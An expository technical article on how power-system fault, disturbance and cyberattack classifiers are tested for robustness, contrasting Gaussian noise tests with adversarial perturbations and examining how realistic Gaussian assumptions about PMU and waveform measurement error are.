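# Gaussian noise tests and adversarial perturbations in the evaluation of power-system classifiers

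## Power-system detectors and two meanings of robustness

A power-system detector is a classifier, usually a trained machine-learning model, that decides from measurements whether an event such as a fault, a disturbance or a cyberattack has occurred. Many of these models learn from simulated signals, which are cleaner than real measurements, so engineers often check a finished detector by adding white Gaussian noise to its test data. This noise consists of random values drawn independently for each sample of the signal from a normal distribution with mean zero. Engineers express its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB), where a lower figure means more noise. A typical example is *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026), a study of aircraft power systems. It reports 86.55% accuracy at 2.5 dB and 71.26% at 0 dB, where the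 noise is as strong as the signal, and presents the gradual decline as evidence of reliability.

Researchers who study adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err, use "robust" differently. They call a classifier robust at an input if no change up to a given size alters its answer. A detector can do well on the noise test and still fail under an adversarial perturbation much smaller than the noise, so it is unclear what the noise test proves.

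### Three detectors

Power-quality classifiers identify disturbances in the voltage waveform. A sag is a short drop in voltage, a swell is a short rise, and harmonics are distortions at multiples of the grid's frequency. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) trained a neural network that takes in 640 voltage samples, covering ten cycles at 50 Hz. It assigns them to one of 16 classes, which are the undisturbed wave and 15 kinds of disturbance, including mixtures such as flicker with a sag.

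Fault classifiers have much less time. A fault is an abnormal electrical condition such as a short circuit, and a protective relay has to signal the circuit breakers to open within a few cycles. According to *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), conventional relays distinguish fault types only implicitly, through specialised designs. A distance relay, for example, infers the type from the impedance it measures. In *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) trained models to output the type directly. Their eleven classes are "no fault" and ten short circuits, which differ in which of the three phases touch one another or the ground. The shortest input is a 10-millisecond window with 64 samples of three voltages and three currents at each of eight relays,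 which makes 3,072 numbers.

The remaining example concerns detectors that protect a transformer's differential relay from falsified measurements. The relay compares the current on the two sides of the transformer and disconnects the transformer when the difference is large, which normally means an internal fault. An attacker who falsifies the measurements on their way to the relay can make it disconnect a healthy transformer. In *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell such falsified currents from a real fault, using 32 time steps of six currents, or 192 numbers.

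"Attack" has two meanings here. One is the falsification of currents, which the detector is designed to detect. The other is an adversarial perturbation, a further change to the same numbers that targets the detector itself. Saber and colleagues tested their models on falsified currents and left adversarial perturbations to future work.

### Scores, and why accuracy misleads

Engineers fit a model's parameters on a training set and score the model on a test set of examples not used in the fitting. If examples overlap, a model could score well because the test set contains near-copies of its training data. To prevent this, Oelhaf and colleagues, who cut each simulated run into overlapping windows that start 5 milliseconds apart, kept all the windows from one run on the same side of the split.

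Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real events that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other examples that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms raised by real events. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

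Suppose 20 of 1,000 test windows contain a fault. One detector never raises an alarm, while another catches 18 of the faults and raises 30 false alarms.

| | Silent detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 3.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

A useless detector can have higher accuracy than a useful one, and real data sets have nearly the same problem. Only 3.2% of the 10-millisecond windows in the data of Oelhaf and colleagues contain a fault, so a model that always answered "no fault" would be about 97% accurate, but its macro-F1 over the eleven classes would be about 0.09. On those windows, their best model, a plain feed-forward neural network, reached a macro-F1 of 0.989. Logistic regression, a linear model, reached 0.104, hardly better than always answering "no fault".

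The relay detectors show the same gap. In tests by Saber and colleagues, logistic regression labelled 97.64% of samples correctly but caught only 68.22% of attacks. It mistook no real fault for an attack, so practically all its errors were missed attacks. These figures imply that attacks made up about 7% of the samples. DistilBERT, a compact language model that received the currents written out as text, was 99.84% accurate and caught 97.62% of attacks. The two models therefore differ by about two percentage points in accuracy but nearly thirty in the share of attacks caught. False alarms also matter, because a detector that mistakes a real fault for an attack can block the command to disconnect a damaged transformer.

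A noise test scored only by accuracy has the same weakness. If noise pushes a detector towards always predicting the more common class, its accuracy settles at that class's share of the data and looks stable.

### The decision boundary and the size of a change

A waveform of 640 samples is a point in a space of 640 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which its answer changes from one class to another. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. For a classifier with two classes that answers by the sign of a function $f$, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, write this distance as

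$$\Delta(x)=\min_{r}\ \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\,f(x+r)\le 0,$$

which is the length of the smallest change $r$ that flips the sign. Readers who know support vector machines will have met "margin" in another sense, as the smallest such distance over all the training points; here it belongs to a single input. For a linear classifier $f(x)=w^{\top}x+b$ the margin is simply $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_2$. Neural networks offer no such formula in general. A perturbation that succeeds against one shows that the margin is no larger than the perturbation's own length, and the true margin may be smaller still.

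The length of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample. If each of 640 samples changes by 0.01 of the nominal voltage, the L-infinity norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is $0.01\sqrt{640}$, about 0.25. If one sample changes by 0.25 and the rest do not change, the L2 norm is about the same, but the L-infinity norm is 25 times as large. A perturbation budget, the largest change that an attacker may make in a test, therefore means little unless the tester names the norm.

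### Average case and worst case

Let $h(x)$ be the class that the model assigns to an input $x$, let $y$ be the correct class, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation. The two meanings of robustness are then

$$
\underbrace{A(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]}_{\text{average case}}
\qquad\qquad
\underbrace{W(x)=1-\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big]}_{\text{worst case}}
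$$

On the left, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $A(x)$, which can take any value from 0 to 1, is the probability that the answer is correct after a random draw of noise is added. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget in the chosen norm $p$, and the bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. $W(x)$ is therefore 1 if no perturbation within the budget causes an error, and 0 if any does. An input that the model already gets wrong has $W(x)=0$, because a perturbation of zero lies within every budget.

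Both definitions follow *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), except that the paper allows any noise distribution that stays inside the budget. It proves that, for any such distribution, worst-case robustness averaged over the data never exceeds average-case robustness. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it never strictly meets this condition, but a tester can cut off the tails or choose a budget that contains nearly all draws.

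*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an example of what the worst-case measure leaves out. The model classifies 99% of the neighbourhood correctly around one input and only 1% around another. Both inputs have $W(x)=0$, although a random change would seldom cause an error at the first and would nearly always cause one at the second. Han and colleagues use this example to argue for the average-case measure when the purpose is to understand or debug a model, and they leave security to the worst-case measure. The average-case measure, however, can miss rare errors. If the model is wrong in one billionth of the neighbourhood, $A(x)$ is almost perfect but $W(x)$ is still 0.

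The usual noise test estimates the average of $A(x)$ over the test set. Chen and colleagues trained a network only on noise-free waveforms and found 98.3% accuracy on clean data and 50.3% at 30 dB, each over 7,500 waveforms. With that many waveforms, one noisy copy of each is enough to estimate the overall average to within about a percentage point, but it provides very little information about any single waveform. Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 noisy copies to estimate $A(x)$ at one input by random sampling, for networks that classify small images.

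### How testers look for the worst case

Testers can't try every perturbation in a budget, so they usually probe $W(x)$ with attacks. In a white-box attack, the tester knows the model fully and computes the perturbation from that knowledge, usually using gradients. In a transferred attack, the tester computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another. In a query-based attack, the tester submits inputs to the model and adjusts the perturbation based on the outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) treat the white-box setting as the proper worst-case evaluation, since an attacker who knows less should do no more damage. A single successful attack of any kind proves that $W(x)=0$, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better one might have worked.

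One of the simplest white-box attacks is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the input would raise the loss. The method moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in that direction, so the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, this is the most damaging perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at most $\varepsilon$, but for a neural network it only approximates the most damaging one, because the gradient describes the loss only close to $x$. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method with $\varepsilon=0.25$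 to a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, using pixel values from 0 to 1, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. It found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, which makes transferred attacks possible. Biggio and Roli trace the broader phenomenon to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful edits could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving the message readable.

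### State estimation and the bad-data test

Grid measurements often face a check that image pixels do not. Control rooms run state estimation, which Kekatos, in *Power System State Estimation*, defines as finding the actual state of the grid from meter readings and grid parameters. The state consists of the voltages, in magnitude and angle, at the grid's nodes. In its linear form the model is one equation,

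$$z=Hv+e,$$

where $z$ holds the $m$ measurements, $v$ the $n$ unknown state variables and $e$ the measurement errors, and the matrix $H$ encodes the layout and electrical properties of the grid. There are more measurements than unknowns, so the estimate $\hat v$ cannot fit them all exactly. The misfit $r=z-H\hat v$ is the residual.

The chi-square bad-data test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the variance $\sigma_i^2$ that the operator expects of that meter's error:

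$$J(\hat v)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

This $J$ is unrelated to the loss $J$ in the attack formula. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the expected variances, $J(\hat v)$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2019) give its mean as $m-n$ too. A value far above that suggests a bad measurement. The notes list ordinary causes, such as a failing transducer or a meter wired backwards. In a worked example in *Bad Data Analysis*, part of the manual for the grid-calculation package JuliaGrid, the observed sum is 69,609, and the threshold at 96% confidence is 10.03. Ordinary Gaussian errors would exceed that threshold 4% of the time.

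The test covers the measurements that enter the state estimator, so it does not protect a detector that reads raw waveforms at a relay. It matters for detectors of false data injection (the falsifying of measurements that an operator or relay receives) that work on the same data as the estimator. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* that a perturbation must then both mislead the detector and keep the residual below the threshold.

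## How the noise is set and how well it matches real measurement error

To run a noise test, an engineer picks an SNR and calculates from the signal how strong the noise must be. Palomares-Salas, Aguado-González and Sierra-Fernández (2025), in *Robustness of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, spell out the calculation for power-quality waveforms. For a signal $x$ of $N$ samples, the whole procedure is:

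1. Measure the signal's average power, $P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n x[n]^2$. Its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) value.
2. Set the standard deviation of the noise to $\sigma=\sqrt{P}\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$.
3. Draw $N$ independent values from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. Add one value to each sample.
5. Give the noisy signal to the classifier and record the answer.
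6. Repeat for every test signal, preferably with several draws each, and then for the next SNR.

"Power" here means the mean square of the numbers, whatever their unit. Step 2 follows from the definition of the SNR in decibels, $10\log_{10}(P_{\text{signal}}/P_{\text{noise}})$. When the formula is written with amplitudes, the 10 becomes a 20 because power is the square of amplitude. For a fixed signal, lowering the SNR by 20 dB therefore multiplies the noise amplitude by ten, and lowering it by 6 dB roughly doubles it. The last column of the table applies the conversion to a 230 V supply.

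| SNR | Noise standard deviation, share of RMS | On a 230 V supply |
|---|---|---|
| 80 dB | 0.01% | 0.02 V |
| 45 dB | 0.56% | 1.3 V |
| 40 dB | 1% | 2.3 V |
| 35 dB | 1.8% | 4.1 V |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 7.3 V |
| 20 dB | 10% | 23 V |
| 10 dB | 32% | 73 V |
| 0 dB | 100% | 230 V |

Because the noise is random, the SNR of any one noisy signal differs slightly from the target. With 640 samples, the noise power typically varies by about 6%, or a quarter of a decibel, from draw to draw. The L2 norm of the noise is nearly constant, at about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. For 640 samples of a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 30 dB, it is about 0.57, which is the value to compare with the L2 norm of an adversarial perturbation.

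### Choices that one decibel figure hides

Step 1 does not specify which values to include when calculating signal power, and the choice can shift a test by several decibels. Suppose an engineer rescales a sine wave to the range from 0 to 1, a common step before training a neural network. The wave becomes $0.5+0.5\sin\omega t$, and its mean square is $0.25+0.125=0.375$. Only 0.125 comes from the oscillation, and the rest comes from the constant offset. If the engineer sets the noise from the total power, the ratio of noise power to oscillation power is three times the labelled value. Since $10\log_{10}3\approx4.8$, a test labelled 30 dB is actually a 25.2 dB test, and the RMS noise is 5.5% of the oscillation's RMS value instead of 3.2%. The label is correct if the engineer adds the noise before rescaling.

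The effect is larger for quantities that barely vary. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) report time-stamped magnitudes and angles of voltages and currents. When a voltage magnitude dips from 1.00 to 0.98, nearly all the signal's power is in its constant part, so noise at an SNR of 40 dB has a standard deviation of about 0.01, half the size of the dip. The problem is worse for phase angles, because an angle's mean square depends on where the zero is set. The same noise can therefore correspond to almost any SNR.

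Engineers can compute the power separately for each signal or once for the whole data set. Under the recipe above, a voltage that stays at half its normal level for the whole window gets half the usual noise. If every signal got the same noise level, that signal's SNR would be 6 dB lower than a normal one's. A single level better matches some real noise, such as a digitiser's rounding error, which does not shrink when the voltage falls. Calibrating each signal separately makes the deepest sags unrealistically clean and adds too much noise to signals with faults, because a large fault current late in a window also raises the noise on the samples before it.

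Pooling can distort the signal-to-noise ratio more when there are several channels. If a voltage channel has an RMS value of 20,000 V and a current channel has an RMS value of 200 A, the voltage accounts for almost all the pooled power. Noise at a nominal 40 dB then has a standard deviation of about 141 in both channels, which is 43 dB for the voltage and 3 dB for the current. Calculating the noise separately for each channel would give 40 dB in both. Adding the noise after standardisation, which gives every channel a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, also treats the channels alike.

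The starting signal may already contain noise. Palomares-Salas and colleagues inserted synthetic disturbances into real voltage recordings, which they had checked for anomalies. If a recording already has an SNR of 35 dB, adding noise at 40 dB lowers the true SNR only to 33.8 dB, so the first step of the test changes the signal very little. They also added noise to only 80% of their signals, so the stated range of 40 to 1 dB does not apply to the other 20%.

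The number of draws matters most when the test set is small. With 500 waveforms, one draw each and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between classifiers may be due to chance. Using the same draws for every classifier makes the comparison fairer, and repeating the test with fresh draws shows how much of the gap comes from the noise.

### How much of the noise reaches the classifier

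Because its values are independent, white noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies. A fault or disturbance usually affects many samples in a coordinated way, so any step that combines samples can keep the signal and cancel much of the noise. Macii, Fontanelli and colleagues, in *Impact of Acquisition Wideband Noise on Synchrophasor Measurements*, give the limit for a sine wave of amplitude $A$. No unbiased estimate of the amplitude can have a variance below roughly

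$$\operatorname{var}(\hat A)\approx\frac{A^2}{\mathrm{SNR}\cdot N},$$

where the SNR is a plain ratio of powers, so 30 dB is 1,000. At 30 dB, the noise on a single sample is 2.2% of the amplitude. An ideal estimate from 640 samples has an error of only 0.13%. Even at 0 dB, the error is about 4%.

This helps to explain how a classifier can work at noise levels that make a plotted waveform unreadable. Small features can also remain measurable. A harmonic with 3% of the main wave's amplitude has about the same power as noise at 30 dB, but an ideal estimate from the same 640 samples would still measure it to within about 4% of its true size. A classifier that fails on such a signal at 30 dB is not using information that the samples still contain.

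The cancellation depends on independence. If $N$ errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

Averaging 640 independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 4% of $\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.01, it falls only to 11%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 71%, and averaging more samples hardly reduces it further. Two noise sources with the same SNR can therefore affect a classifier very differently.

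Some processing increases the effect of white noise. Palomares-Salas and colleagues use the largest derivative of the signal as a feature because it helps detect sudden transients. They sampled at 10 kHz, and at that rate a clean 50 Hz sine wave changes by at most 3.1% of its amplitude between neighbouring samples. The noise in the difference between two samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, which at 30 dB is 3.2% of the amplitude. The noise in this feature is therefore about as large as the biggest step in the clean wave, although the same noise would hardly affect an average over the whole signal. If noise is instead added to the features after they are calculated, the tester chooses how much it affects each one, so results from the two procedures are not comparable even at the same SNR.

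### Where the customary levels come from

*Real-time Faulted Line Localization and PMU Placement in Power Systems* (2018) notes that the IEEE standard for PMUs defines measurement accuracy without specifying an SNR, and that the SNR differs between regions. The study chose a range of 40 to 100 dB, or noise between 1% and 0.001% of the signal, partly following earlier papers. Frigo, Derviškadić and colleagues, in *Statistical Model of Measurement Noise in Real-World PMU-based Acquisitions*, also found no noise requirement in the standard. Macii and colleagues suggest that the standard's writers probably expected manufacturers to make wideband noise negligible by design.

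The standard limits the total vector error instead. A PMU reports a phasor, a complex number $X$ that holds the magnitude and angle of a voltage or current, and the total vector error of a reported value $\hat X$ is

$$\mathrm{TVE}=\frac{|\hat X-X|}{|X|}.$$

According to NIST, the US standards institute, the 2005 version introduced this measure and set limits only for steady conditions. The IEEE (2011) version also covers changing conditions but does not prescribe how a device computes its phasors. The familiar limit is 1%.

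Converting the 1% limit on PMU error to 40 dB is not a reliable way to set a realistic noise level, because the limit covers every kind of error together, including constant ones. On a 60 Hz grid, a constant clock error of 27 microseconds produces the full 1% error without adding any random noise. The limit is also a maximum, and a good device may stay far below it. It applies to phasors, which a PMU computes from many waveform samples, so it does not indicate how noisy the samples themselves are.

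Converting an error limit to an SNR can also go wrong. *Data-driven Identification of Nonlinear Power System Dynamics Using Output-only Measurements* (Sharma, Ajjarapu and Vaidya, 2021), which infers a grid's dynamics from PMU data, cites the PMU standard for an SNR of 20 dB in steady conditions and adds Gaussian noise at that level to all measurements. That noise is 10% of the signal's amplitude, ten times the 1% error limit. The paper shows no derivation, but treating 1% as a ratio of powers instead of amplitudes gives 20 dB.

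A better-founded figure is an SNR of 45 dB, or noise of 0.56%. *A Model-Agnostic Method for PMU Data Recovery Using Optimal Singular Value Thresholding* (2021) gives it as an estimate for real PMUs on transmission grids, with a lower SNR on distribution grids, but takes the number from earlier work. The nearest direct measurement is in *PMU Data Feature Considerations for Realistic, Synthetic Data Generation* (2019), which extracted the noise from one minute of recorded grid frequency and found an SNR of 43.1 dB. This supports the 45 dB figure less strongly than it appears to. Against the full value of a 60 Hz frequency, 43.1 dB would mean noise of 0.42 Hz, far more than the frequency of a large grid normally moves, so the figure presumably refers to something smaller, such as the variation around 60 Hz. The study also subtracted a moving median over 90 readings, about three seconds, and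 treated the remainder as noise, so any error that lasts much longer than three seconds would count as signal.

Frigo and colleagues measured the noise on raw waveforms. They recorded three voltages at a 20 kV substation on a university campus in Lausanne, 50,000 times a second. They removed the main 50 Hz wave, its harmonics and any other distinct frequency from each 200-millisecond window, and then removed a slow drift. Treating the remainder as noise gave SNRs of 34.3, 35.2 and 34.6 dB. Their simulations had covered 40 to 60 dB, so the real signal was noisier than any they had simulated.

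The figures of 35 dB for waveforms and 45 dB for PMU data are compatible because they apply to different stages of measurement. White noise at 35 dB on a waveform sampled at 50 kHz would add a vector error of only about 0.03% to an ideal phasor estimate over ten cycles, according to the formulas of Macii and colleagues. A detector that uses waveforms therefore needs a different noise level from one that uses PMU data, even on the same grid.

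The low end of many test ranges is meant to find the point at which accuracy collapses. Palomares-Salas and colleagues, for example, went down to 1 dB, where the noise is nearly 90% of the signal. That is a legitimate stress test, but nothing in the field measurements above suggests that instruments normally add that much noise. In the Lausanne waveforms, harmonic distortion was about 20%, more than ten times the noise. A fault classifier trained on clean simulated waves would encounter both, but adding white noise to the test data reproduces only the noise.

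### Are the errors Gaussian?

Measuring the error of an installed PMU is difficult because nobody knows the true value. One approach is to filter the data and treat the rapid fluctuations as error. Salls, Ramírez Torres and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Characterization of Random Errors Present in Synchrophasor Measurements*, describe a 2016 study in which Brown and colleagues applied this method to field data and found zero-mean Gaussian noise. The result depends on the filter separating error from real changes in the grid.

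Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Gaussian Assumption of PMU Measurement Error Using Field Data*, avoided filtering by using redundant measurements. Some substations have two PMUs that measure the same voltage whenever the circuit breakers between them are closed. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the true value and leaves the difference between the two errors. If both errors are independent and Gaussian, the difference must be Gaussian too, so a non-Gaussian difference means the errors are not both independent and Gaussian. Wang and colleagues applied the Shapiro-Wilk normality test to nine such sets of measurements, covering 18 nodes of the western North American grid, and none passed.

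The errors resembled Student's t, logistic or Laplace distributions, whose long tails produce more large errors than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A Gaussian error exceeds four standard deviations about once in 16,000 readings, whereas a Student's t error with three degrees of freedom does so about once in 160, even though both can have the same SNR. Wang and colleagues declined to recommend a single replacement distribution, because the errors change with operating conditions, ageing equipment and communication noise.

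Huang, Thimmisetty and colleagues (2018), in *Power Distribution System Synchrophasors with Non-Gaussian Errors*, applied the same idea to pairs of identical devices on distribution grids. One pair consisted of micro-PMUs, high-precision devices that report 120 times a second, and the other of ordinary PMUs that report 60 times a second. The researchers split the differences between paired readings into windows and counted how many windows failed the Shapiro-Wilk test at the 5% level. About 5% would fail if the data were Gaussian.

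| Window | Micro-PMU, angle | Micro-PMU, magnitude | PMU, angle | PMU, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 89.5% | 74.5% | 44% | 4% |
| 5 seconds | 99% | 98.5% | 96% | 84% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 92% |

In one-second windows, a test for normality could not distinguish the ordinary PMUs' magnitude errors from Gaussian noise. Nearly every ten-second window failed the test. More windows failed partly because a test on 600 readings detects smaller departures than a test on 60. But errors that are roughly Gaussian at any moment, and whose average or spread changes slowly, would produce the same pattern. Huang and colleagues also ran a laboratory test with a simulated signal and a calibrator. Every five-second window of magnitude errors failed, even with only 50 readings each, so field disturbances cannot be the whole explanation.

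The most controlled evidence against the Gaussian assumption comes from Salls and colleagues, who used a calibrator with a guaranteed accuracy of 0.007% to feed signals to two PMUs, a P-class device built for fast response in protection and an M-class device built for precise measurement. The signals varied slowly in amplitude, phase or frequency, as they do on a grid in normal operation, and each test yielded 18,000 readings. When the phase varied slowly, the P-class device's angle errors formed two peaks and the M-class device's formed five. A slow oscillation produces two peaks in a histogram, so some of the apparently random error may have followed the test signal.

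Their tables also show that the P-class device's angle error was mostly constant, which matters more for noise tests than the number of peaks. In the same test, the error averaged 0.361 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.008 degrees, so the constant part was 46 times as large as the scatter. Converted to vector error, the constant part is 0.63%, against a limit of 1%, and the scatter is 0.014%, equivalent to an SNR of about 77 dB. A noise test at 40 dB would exaggerate this device's scatter about seventyfold and leave out its main error, because the added noise has a mean of zero.

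Other laboratory work at least partly supports the Gaussian model. In *On the Variability of Random Errors Distribution in PMUs*, Castello, Muscas and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial devices from one manufacturer and could always fit a Gaussian to the magnitude errors. The angle errors departed only modestly from a Gaussian. *A Statistical Investigation of PMU* tested the current measurements of two commercial devices and also found Gaussian magnitude errors. Angle errors could be non-Gaussian in an accurate device, where time synchronisation was the main source of error.

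Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement conditions. Both of these studies were done in controlled laboratory settings, which the second chose explicitly to keep the error statistics constant during the test. Wang and colleagues sampled a working grid, and Salls and colleagues varied the input. A common compromise is a Gaussian mixture, which draws each error from one of several normal distributions with different means and spreads. Varghese, Pal and Dasarathy (2022), in *Transmission Line Parameter Estimation Under Non-Gaussian Measurement Noise*, use it for PMU data and consider it especially suitable for current measurements.

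The Gaussian model is better supported for raw waveforms, though the evidence comes from few places. A histogram of the noise that Frigo and colleagues extracted closely matched a bell curve. They also cite a one-sample t-test as proof of normality, but that test checks whether the mean has a given value and provides little information about the shape of the distribution. They had removed the slow part of the error beforehand, so the remainder looks whiter than the full error was.

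### Two detectors under other kinds of noise

Whether a wrong noise model matters depends on the detector. Two studies from late 2026 tested this with attackers who use a neural network to replace a grid's measurements with synthetic ones. The network, trained on past measurements, reproduces their predictable part well but tends to leave out the meters' random errors, which it cannot predict. The synthetic data therefore fit the grid equations better than real data do, which makes the bad-data statistic $J$ unusually small. The conventional test flags only large values of $J$, so it misses the false measurements.

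Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, use a two-sided test that raises an alarm when $J$ is either too low or too high. On a standard 14-node test grid with 68 measurements and 27 unknowns, normal data had a median $J$ of 40.2, and three kinds of attack had medians between 1.9 and 10.0. The two-sided test caught 89% to 93% of the attacks, with false alarms on 4% of normal cases. The conventional test caught at most 5% of the attacks.

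These results used independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1% of each channel's nominal value. Liu and colleagues then varied the noise for one of the attacks, retraining the attacker's network each time. Changing the Gaussian noise from 0.5% to 3%, or roughly from 46 to 30 dB, made almost no difference, and the two-sided test caught at least 97.7% of attacks at every level. This is unsurprising because $J$ is calculated by dividing each residual by the expected size of the noise. Someone who ran only a conventional sweep over SNRs would have concluded from this result that the detector was robust.

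Changing the kind of noise had larger effects. With thresholds recalibrated on normal data for each kind, the detection rate was 88.2% for uniform noise, 85.3% for Laplace noise, 75.6% for Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom and 70.4% for correlated noise. The Gaussian reference was 99.8%, but comparing against it overstates the drop, because the same type of attack under the same Gaussian noise had a detection rate of 89% in the main experiment. Retraining the attacker's network can apparently move the result by ten points, so only the rates for Student's t and correlated noise are clearly lower than the Gaussian rate.

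The conventional test's threshold assumes independent Gaussian errors and is designed to give false alarms on 5% of normal cases. Under correlated noise, the rate rose to 22% because the errors were no longer independent. Correlation also harmed the two-sided test most, but long tails were nearly as harmful, so the assumption that the noise is Gaussian mattered there too.

In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested the effects of the noise distribution and of correlation between measurements separately. They set the thresholds of a two-sided test on one layout of the 14-node grid and applied them unchanged to three others, in which lines had been added or removed. Across the four layouts, the F1 score was between 0.959 and 0.967 under Gaussian noise and between 0.954 and 0.979 under independent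 Laplace, Student's t and uniform noise. It fell to about 0.64 under Gaussian noise with a correlation of 0.5 between measurements.

An F1 score of 0.64 is very poor here. Half of the test cases were attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.67. If the false-alarm rate stayed near its target of 5%, the test missed about half of the attacks.

The mathematics explains why shape mattered so little. Let $w$ be the vector of measurement errors, each divided by its expected standard deviation. For small errors,

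$$J=w^{\top}Pw,\qquad \mathbb E[J]=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(P\operatorname{Cov}(w)\big),$$

where the matrix $P$ removes whatever part of the errors the state estimate can absorb. If the errors are independent and have the expected variances, $\operatorname{Cov}(w)$ is the identity matrix and the mean of $J$ is $68-27=41$, for a Gaussian or any other shape. Correlation changes $\operatorname{Cov}(w)$ and with it both the mean and the spread of $J$. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch between the real noise and the independent errors that the estimator assumes. In this study, then, the detector needed noise that was independent between channels and hardly needed it to be Gaussian.

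The correlation of 0.5 was chosen for the test rather than measured. Correlated errors are plausible because a meter often calculates active and reactive power from the same voltage and current readings, so an error in either reading affects both results. The field studies of paired PMUs cannot measure the strength of such correlations because they subtract one device's reading from the other's, which cancels any error the two devices share.

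## Testing a trained classifier without retraining it

An engineer who has chosen a noise level must also decide whether to add the noise to the test data alone or to the training data as well. Papers on power-system classifiers report at least three different experiments as robustness to noise. Let $a(s,t)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on data with noise level $s$ and tested on data with noise level $t$. The three experiments measure

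$$a(\text{clean},t),\qquad a(\text{mixed},t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a(t,t).$$

| Experiment | Training data | Same model at every test level? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, $a(\text{clean},t)$ | No added noise | Yes | What happens when noise appears that the designers did not prepare for? |
| Noise augmentation, $a(\text{mixed},t)$ | Random noise added so that the model learns to tolerate it | Yes | How well does the preparation work, and how far beyond the training noise does it reach? |
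| Retraining, $a(t,t)$ | The same noise level as the test data | No | Can this kind of model still learn the task from signals this noisy? |

A frozen-model test runs a trained classifier on altered data without changing its parameters. The classifier may have been trained on clean data or on data augmented with noise, but it is not retrained for the test. This matters because a relay in service cannot retrain itself when a current transformer degrades, and its owner may not know that the noise has changed. If a classifier is retrained for each noise condition, the resulting performance curve describes a series of models, each tested on the noise it was trained for, so it can't show how any one of them would respond to unforeseen noise. A model trained with noise augmentation is tested on unforeseen noise only if the test noise is stronger than its training noise or of a different kind.

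### What retraining measures

Velichkovska, Markovska and colleagues, in *Classifying Power Quality Disturbances in Noisy Conditions using Machine Learning*, trained separate models at 20, 30, 40 and 50 dB, plus one on a mixture of levels from 20 to 50 dB. They used 1,000 training signals and 1,000 test signals for each of 21 classes. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was 98% or 99% accurate at every level with all 794 features computed from each signal. With a much smaller set of selected features, its accuracy was 90% at 50 dB and 78% at 20 dB. They do not report how a model trained at 50 dB performs at 20 dB, which the owner of a deployed classifier would need to know.

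Each point on a retrained curve comes from a different model, so the curve can also dip as noise decreases. A single decision tree using all the features scored 29% at 20 dB, 17% at 30 dB and 29% at 40 dB. Less noise is unlikely to make the signals harder to classify, so the dip probably comes from training a new tree for each noise level.

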